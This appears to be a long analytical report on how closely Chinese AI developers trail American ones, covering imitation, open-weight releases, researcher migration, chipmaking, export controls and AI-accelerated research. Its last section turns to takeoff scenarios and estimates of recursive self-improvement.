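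In Epoch AI's estimates, R1 seems to have taken a tenth as much compute as o1, but most of that difference is between their base models, because the o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little. The comparison therefore suggests that DeepSeek pre-trained V3 with relatively little compute, but it is weak evidence of how much compute DeepSeek needed to copy the reasoning. The 130-day lag is also uncertain. The true lag would be longer if OpenAI finished o1 some time before announcing it, as it probably did. On the other hand, Epoch AI relays an unconfirmed account that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

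RoseTTAFold is better evidence of how much an outline helps, because the effect of the missing details can be measured. The team had decades of experience in protein modelling and still fell ten points short of AlphaFold 2. Once DeepMind released its code with its paper, anyone could run AlphaFold 2.

Neither case implies that copying ideas can make up for having far less compute, and Epoch AI doubts that it can. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could get the answers from other people's papers. Research on other industries also suggests that firms benefit moderately from each other's research. In one estimate, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar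 technology raise their research spending by 10%.

### What an open-weight release passes on

An open-weight release gives away the finished model, often with a technical report that describes its design and some of its training. It rarely includes the training data or the full software used to clean the data, train the model and check the results. The Olmo models, from the American non-profit Ai2, are an exception. Someone who downloads a typical open-weight model can run, adapt and distil it but couldn't rebuild it from scratch, and the same is true of someone who steals a model's weights.

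Recent open-weight releases have come close to the frontier. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and that this was the best result yet for a model whose weights were due to be released. Moonshot then put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for anyone to deploy (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). On 1 December Amazon published Ergo, its first open-weight model, which has 1.1 trillion weights (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026).

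These releases matter most to people who could never have trained such a model. The 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would cost about $2.6 million, at about $40,000 each including a share of the server. That is a small fraction of the cost of developing a leading system, and a small country's government or a medium-sized company could afford it. A start-up can rent the hardware by the hour or pay a cloud provider to run the model.

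The savings are smaller for heavy users. Thompson (2026) points out in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that free weights remove the one-time cost of research but not the cost of running the model, which grows with every customer. Kimi K3's output cost $15 per million tokens when it came out, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But K3 reportedly used many more tokens to reach an answer, and if it used twice as many, its price advantage on output would disappear.

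Amazon (2026) tested its open model, Ergo, and other models on software tasks from its own businesses, which it had kept out of Ergo's training. Ergo solved 65.4% of them at an average cost of $1.41 a task, and K3.1 Pro, another open model, solved 58.6% at $1.58. GPT-5.5, which had led the closed models in April, solved 55.3%, while the best closed model, Opus 5.5, solved 85.3%. The open models were much further behind on very long tasks, where Ergo solved 20.5% and the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 solved 72.6%. Amazon chose the tasks and wants customers for Ergo, so the comparison may flatter Ergo, but this hardly explains why K3.1 Pro also beat GPT-5.5. A small firm in December could evidently download a model that did this kind of work at least as well as anything it could have bought from OpenAI in the spring.

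A country that depends on such releases gains ability but not much independence, because its model would soon be obsolete if Moonshot and Amazon stopped publishing. The developer also decides what the release contains. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before it published the weights. A government with its own hacking experts and data could probably train some of that ability back in, but the countries that most need other countries' models are the least likely to have those experts and data.

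### Borrowing in the other direction

American companies borrow from Chinese ones too. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that many American start-ups were building on Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models, usually because they performed well for the price. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the practice had spread to prominent American developers by July 2026.

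Open models help the leading American AI companies less than they help companies that only use AI, because the leaders already have better models. The leaders gain more from papers. DeepSeek published GRPO and a design that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and any American developer can use both. Epoch AI argues that the big companies still follow the academic literature for this reason, and that they can copy smaller rivals as easily as the rivals can copy them.

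Publishing a technique doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. If the leader has ten units of compute and the follower has one, a published technique that makes every unit twice as productive gives them the equivalent of twenty and two, and the leader is still ten times ahead. Some techniques work better at larger scale, and Epoch AI gives the transformer as an example. If a technique tripled the leader's effective compute but only doubled the follower's, the leader would be fifteen times ahead.

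Openness therefore favours the follower mainly when the leader has more to reveal. Leaders probably still have more to reveal about the most valuable methods, since OpenAI and Google developed the transformer-based language model and the first reasoning models. But a follower that publishes its best ideas while the leader publishes little gives up part of its advantage of backwardness.

### Researchers who move

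Researchers who change employers take tacit knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and which questions are worth asking. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research organisation, says this would be her strategic worry about Chinese scientists going home. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI for the Chinese internet company Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. No law stops people from using their general skill and experience in a new job, but copying documents can lead to prison, as it did for Linwei Ding.

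Most leading Chinese researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 of them who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and published at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. But these counts don't show how much those who left went on to achieve. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who in 2023 founded Moonshot, the company that made the best open-weight model of 2026. He had finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years, and The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that he turned down Apple and the chance of research posts at Stanford and MIT.

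The larger change is that fewer Chinese researchers leave home. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
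| Share of those who work in China | 57% | 69% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives the share of authors who both studied and work in China, which rose from 26% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Nearly all of the 41% who work in China therefore took their first degree there. About half of the increase came from China producing a larger share of the world's researchers, and half from more of them staying. The United States still gains researchers from migration, with a net inflow of 2,145 in the sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

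These figures probably overstate how far the frontier has moved. They count people who publish at one conference, so they may miss the staff of a company that keeps its methods secret. Google employed more of these authors than any other institution in 2022, and Peking University did in 2025, a change that could be partly due to secrecy. The 2025 survey also used a much larger sample than the earlier one and relied on career histories that researchers entered themselves, as Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

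DeepSeek is a useful test case because its staff have published papers on frontier models. *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), a Hoover Institution study, examines the careers of 356 researchers who contributed to DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose employers could be traced, 53.5% had never worked or studied outside China. The share was about the same in April 2025, three months after R1, so DeepSeek's success can't have depended mainly on people who had learned the work in America. Experience abroad may still have helped a good deal, because the 80 researchers with an American affiliation were the most cited. Of the researchers who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China, but this is unsurprising because they were all selected for having written papers for a Chinese company.

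Pay is still higher in the United States. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are worth about twice as much even after adjusting for lower prices in China. The gap may matter less at the top. According to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), the best-paid specialists in China now earn 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. Lee adds that many Chinese researchers feel their careers stall in American companies because of prejudice.

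Researchers also move between Chinese companies. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team within a year, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Moves like these spread what one follower has learned to the others, though they don't bring in anything new from the leader.

China and the United States are both making it harder for researchers to move. Chinese companies have asked senior AI researchers to hand over their passports, first at DeepSeek and by May 2026 at other private firms, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. New Chinese investment rules that took effect on 1 July also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The curbs may stop some secrets and people from leaving, but they also cut Chinese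 researchers off from conferences and colleagues abroad, and a country that is behind gains more from such contact than it loses. The United States has proposed a $103,265 fee for new skilled-worker visas. If the fee deters Chinese graduates from coming, it will help China keep them.

### Whether these routes are narrowing

Leading AI labs have become much more secretive about their methods. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the size of the model and the sources of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld both, citing competition and safety. DeepSeek had less published information about OpenAI's o1 than a follower would have had about a leading model a few years earlier, but it still caught up within months.

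Companies have moved in both directions on open weights. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Meta, once the main American backer of open models, prepared to keep its next generation closed, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Muse Spark Open, one such version, solved 28.1% of Amazon's software tasks, less than half Ergo's score. Baidu, by contrast, opened ERNIE 4.5 after seeing the response to R1.

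K3.1 Pro and Ergo both appeared within a month, so openness is not disappearing. But both come from companies that are behind the leaders and have commercial reasons to publish. Moonshot gets users who might otherwise ignore a Chinese start-up. Amazon says its customers want control over the models they use, and it also rents out the computers to run them on, including its own chips, for which it has optimised Ergo. A company that drew level with Anthropic or OpenAI would give up more by publishing its weights, and Alibaba's practice suggests it might keep them closed. Open releases will probably keep spreading ability from slightly behind the frontier, as long as at least one strong follower finds it worthwhile. They are much less likely to spread the leader's own best model.

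## Chips and computing power as the hardest part to copy

Few organisations could have trained the Kimi models, even though anyone can download them, and Moonshot relied on American chips to train them. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) says in the newsletter issue *AI* that Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that this access was vital in training Kimi K3. A new American rule began to close that route on 19 November 2026.

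Gilli and Gilli argued that imitation saves time and money only if entry barriers are low and the leader's know-how spreads before the product is obsolete. AI mostly meets the second condition, since papers, open weights, former employees and distillation have kept followers within months of the frontier. Entry barriers were also low in 2012, when three researchers in Toronto trained the world's best image-recognition network on two gaming cards. A frontier developer now needs tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and even rich American companies can't get as many as they want. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production was now limiting the whole AI build-out and that new factories take years to add.

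### How far the comparison with a fighter goes

In a 2019 policy brief, Gilli and Gilli doubted the common view that AI would offer a cheap way round the need for an old and expensive defence industry. Their reason, according to the abstract in NATO Defense College's *New RD Publication* (2019), was that complexity was making every kind of weapons development harder.

Advanced chips are hard to copy. Like a fighter jet, an advanced chip has a vast number of parts that must all work together, and a tiny flaw can ruin it. Chipmakers also need engineers with years of experience and machines that have few other uses.

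An AI model is easier to copy than a stealth aircraft. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing, and even an imperfect imitation is useful. A much smaller student model can perform nearly as well as its teacher, whereas a few protruding screws can ruin an aircraft's stealth.

Unlike fighters, chips are also ordinary commercial goods. No air force rents its best aircraft to a rival, but Nvidia sold chips to Chinese companies for years, and cloud companies rented out more. A follower doesn't need its own chip industry as long as somebody will sell or rent it chips. The barrier to entry in AI is therefore partly legal, and a government can raise or lower it much faster than anyone can build a factory.

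### Why only one company makes the best chipmaking machines

A chip factory builds up its chips in dozens of layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film and transfers the pattern to the material underneath. This process is called lithography. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

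d = kλ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in a good factory. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of up to 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33, they can print lines of about 12 nanometres.

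Light of that wavelength is very hard to make and control. In an EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of it, and after ten mirrors less than 3% is left. The source therefore has to be extremely bright and the mirrors almost perfectly smooth. The wafer also has to stay aligned to within a few nanometres as it moves quickly beneath them.

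Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It spent nearly two decades and more than €6 billion developing them, and its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up. ASML buys its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and acquired the American firm that developed the light source. Three of its biggest customers helped pay for the work. A second manufacturer would have to repeat most of this to sell to a handful of chipmakers that already have a supplier, so private firms have little reason to try. China's government has a much stronger reason, because the Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

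Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government reportedly wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. In a September 2026 report on Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, Epoch AI likewise said that Chinese EUV machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers didn't start volume production with EUV until around 2019. China may well be quicker because it has hired people who have done the work before, but making the light is an early step.

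SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use deep ultraviolet machines. It prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times with slightly shifted masks, which is slower, costs more and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage until at least 2030.

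### Yields and memory

Random defects ruin some of the dies, or pieces of silicon, on every wafer. If there are on average D defects per square centimetre, the share of dies of area A with no defects is e^(−DA). If D is 0.2, a die of 665 square millimetres has a 26% chance of having no defects, and one of 400 square millimetres has a 45% chance. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, relies much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, probably to get more working chips from each wafer.

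On paper, the Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and less than a sixth that of Nvidia's current B300. China's best AI chips are therefore about four years behind, while its best AI models are only months behind.

Memory limits Huawei even more than transistors do. A chip running a language model has to keep reading the model's weights, so fast chips need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and connecting them with thousands of tiny wires. China has only begun to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half will use slower memory, about 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

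The stockpile will probably run out this year. Using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make chips in 2028 with about as much total computing power as a million H100s, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Epoch AI estimates that even if China's memory industry grows faster than analysts expect, Huawei's output in 2030 will be no more than 18% of Epoch's forecast for Nvidia in 2028.

These estimates compare chips by their rated speed, which probably overstates Huawei's output in one way and understates it in another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so customers get less of the rated speed in practice. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. But Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, which matters more than speed for some work. By that measure,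 its output could reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei also plans to link 8,192 chips into one system in late 2026 and 15,488 a year later, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. It hasn't published the figures that would show how well such a large system works.

### The compute gap in numbers

Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same rated speed.

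| Measure | Leader | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI compute since 2022, by location | United States, 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Large data centres, November 2026 | Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents | Huawei's Horinger site, 81,000 | 14 to 1 |
| Chips made in 2026 | Nvidia, 23 million H100-equivalents | Huawei, 880,000 | 26 to 1 |
| Spending on compute in 2025 | Anthropic | MiniMax and Z.ai together | over 10 to 1 |

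The shares in the first row come from import records and, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, include chips that China makes itself. They are based on where chips are located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count as Chinese.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite photographs to estimate the computing power of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimated the buildings' electrical power from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contained. The site could have anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of the computing power of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely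 to match or slightly exceed Horinger, though they may have missed some. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

The gap between Huawei's Horinger site and the largest site is growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site would have about 5 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, and Horinger would fall from 7% of the largest site's computing power to about 3%.

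China has plenty of electricity, which Yew and Wen (2026) present as its one advantage in the AI race with the US. Cheap power helps Huawei run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

### Can cleverness offset a tenfold gap?

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete at the frontier, and concluded that it probably couldn't. A method for saving compute narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. Epoch AI applied this test to three methods:

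- **Better algorithms.** A shortage of chips pushes developers to find savings and take risks with new designs. But testing ideas takes most of a developer's compute, so the richer company can test more of them.
- **Replication.** Copying works in both directions, so it does little to change the ratio.
- **Distillation.** This does favour the follower, but the several-fold saving probably falls short of tenfold.

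The conclusion is reasonable but less certain than it sounds. Savings multiply, so a follower that cut its computing needs by a factor of 4 through distillation and by a factor of 2.5 through everything else would make up the full factor of 10. Epoch AI's guesses are only slightly lower, and it admits they rest on limited evidence.

The tenfold figure also comes from comparing Anthropic with two start-ups, which are much smaller than Alibaba and ByteDance. Compute alone doesn't determine the ranking, since Epoch AI notes that the best American and Chinese models aren't always the ones that took the most compute to train.

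More importantly, Epoch AI asked whether a compute-poor developer could compete at the frontier, whereas a theory of restraint needs to know how far behind it would be. A rough calculation is possible. RAND's figures for 2012 to 2023 imply that effective compute, which combines more chips with better methods, grew about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods would have a lag of

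ln(10) / ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

If distillation made up for a factor of three in compute, the lag would fall to about five months, close to what evaluators measure. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5 times a year. If training compute has slowed as much, the same gap in compute would mean a lag of about 14 months without distillation and seven with it. The calculation assumes that followers learn the leader's methods immediately, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a tenfold gap in compute is compatible with a lag of well under a year, and that the lag stays constant as long as the ratio does.

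Epoch AI thinks the ratio has been fairly steady so far, and that this is why Chinese models haven't fallen further behind. It doesn't expect the gap to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### What American export controls forbid

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revised the rules repeatedly, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

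- In December 2024 it tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing parts, in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). Chinese firms had by then stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory.
- In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. The next administration announced in May that it wouldn't enforce it.
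- In January 2026 it relaxed the treatment of some chips. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge applications to export them to China case by case instead of presuming they will refuse. The Federal Register text limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States.
- In November 2026 it restricted rented compute.

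BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies getting round the chip controls through data centres in other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains how it works. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that it knows will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of about that speed, so the threshold leaves room for ordinary business use but not for training a frontier model. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked sites.

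Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get one. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

### Do the controls hold China back?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China has the talent, energy and data to compete but lacks the chips, and that its developers have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing these routes. Anthropic competes with these developers and would gain from such a lead. On the rough calculation above, a 12-month lead would require a compute advantage of between 7 and 15 to one. A 24-month lead would require between 50 and 225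 to one, which seems possible only if China had to rely almost entirely on its own chips.

DeepSeek's experience supports the claim that the shortage matters. It tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

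Critics of the controls reply that smugglers get around them. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Customs records point to Malaysia as one possible route, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Members of Congress are also examining whether officials mishandled a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

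Renting has been at least as important. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, puts the foreign compute that China can use remotely at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and a projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei will make this year. Renting was legal under the controls until November.

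The leaks show that the old controls were weak and that Chinese developers badly wanted American chips. Few people would risk prison to smuggle Nvidia's chips if Huawei's were nearly as good.

The other main objection is that export controls push China to become self-sufficient. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware has improved a good deal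 since DeepSeek's failed attempt.

Anthropic answers that China was spending heavily on chips years before the export controls. That is true, but Huawei also needed demanding customers to find the faults in its software. Without the controls it would have had few, because Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The controls have probably made Huawei's software better than it would have been. They are much less likely to have sped up China's progress on EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory, where the obstacle is manufacturing skill.

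China's government causes some of the chip shortage itself by discouraging purchases from Nvidia. According to Parekh, it has been blocking imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, and on 17 November Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China.

The effect of resuming sales is easier to estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029, which fits Epoch AI's forecasts. The paper also claims that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. That doesn't fit the forecasts, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 production would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is making this year.

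The controls therefore seem to give the United States an advantage of several years in chips, but to make the Chinese chip industry stronger later. That tradeoff is good if the most important developments in AI come before the early 2030s, and worse if they come afterwards.

It is too early to judge the November rule. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, but Chinese firms may still be able to rent through intermediaries. In October, before the rule, DeepSeek researchers estimated that a complete end to distillation could increase the lag to nine months, from between three and six. Their estimate did not consider the loss of rented chips. The Chinese models of early 2027 will mostly come from training runs that started before the deadline for existing data centres. Models released later in the year will be a better test, because their developers will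 have had to train them on whatever chips they could still get.

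## How faster research or withheld models would change the lag

Chip controls affect the follower, but the lag also depends on whether the leader speeds up, keeps its best models to itself or chooses to slow down. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why the leader's speed matters by comparing the usual lag between rival technology projects with the "takeoff", his term for the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

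If the takeoff lasted days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started, while over decades several projects would go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if it took months or years, so a lot depends on how long lags usually are. His examples include the main arms and space races of the twentieth century. He gave only the years, and the lags below are calculated from the dates of the events.

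| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, early 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | under 1 month |
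| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

Two of the shorter lags depend on a loose definition of catching up. Alan Shepard, the first American in space, flew 23 days after Yuri Gagarin but didn't go into orbit, and John Glenn orbited ten months after Gagarin. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a less advanced design than the American one, and the Soviets didn't test a comparable bomb until November 1955. Today's AI lag of roughly three to eight months is short by these standards.

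In one of Bostrom's examples, the takeoff lasts a year and the follower starts six months after the leader. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. After that the AI does most of it, and needs only three more months to become superintelligent. The leader finishes three months before the follower's AI starts doing most of the work. The follower repeats the leader's progress exactly, so it stays six months behind throughout, but the gap in capability becomes enormous.

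### A faster frontier in the catch-up model

Nelson and Phelps's model gives a milder version of the same result. The frontier grows at rate g, and the follower closes the gap at rate φ. These rates are illustrative, not estimates for any real developer.

| | g | φ | Lag | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 2 | 5.4 months | 1.25 times |
| Faster frontier | 2 | 2 | 4.2 months | 2 times |
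| Faster frontier, fewer ways to copy | 2 | 1 | 6.6 months | 3 times |

When the frontier speeds up, the follower has more to copy and speeds up too, so the lag gets slightly shorter. But each month at the frontier brings four times as much growth, so the leader's advantage increases. In the last row, the leader has also closed some of the channels that followers learn through, which halves φ. The lag is then only 1.2 months longer than in the original example, but the leader is three times as capable as the follower instead of 1.25 times.

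The table shows where the lag settles, but the lag can be even more misleading before then. If the frontier speeds up and the channels close on the same day, the follower takes about four months to reach the level the leader had that day. Its lag is then about four months, down from 5.4. An observer would think the follower was catching up, although the leader's advantage had already grown to a factor of 2.

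The length of task that a model can finish can be meaningfully compared as a ratio, unlike test scores. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months for software work, so a follower eight months behind can finish tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would limit the follower to tasks a sixteenth as long.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

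OpenAI's researchers were doubling their spending on the company's coding agent every month, according to figures OpenAI had published by September 2026. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that he found this the most striking of OpenAI's figures. But some of the spending might be on work the researchers had previously done with ChatGPT. Spending also doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result, because the tasks that agents can't do may still limit the pace.

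METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but thought other causes had influenced its start in late 2025.

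Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and that most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The leading public score on Epoch AI's index has risen about twice as fast since December 2025 as before, which supports the higher figure, but this comparison uses only a few models.

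Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the real reason, Anthropic thinks rivals could learn something valuable from a written description of its research, which fits the evidence that methods spread easily.

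Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration appears when internal models are included. Anthropic said in August that AI was not yet doubling its research speed, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

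### Whether the lead could feed on itself

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation faster still. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it may already be well under way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if progress has doubled, researchers must have become far more than twice as productive:

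1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Suppose each had supplied half of it, and compute kept growing at the old rate. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace depends on the square root of each, so improving methods three times as fast takes nine times as much work.
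3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more work still.

Cotra estimates a speed-up of about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report. Both numbers are very uncertain, since the first relies on a simple formula and the second on people's impressions of their own productivity. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a takeoff that short, a follower several months behind would be in much the same position as the follower in Bostrom's example.

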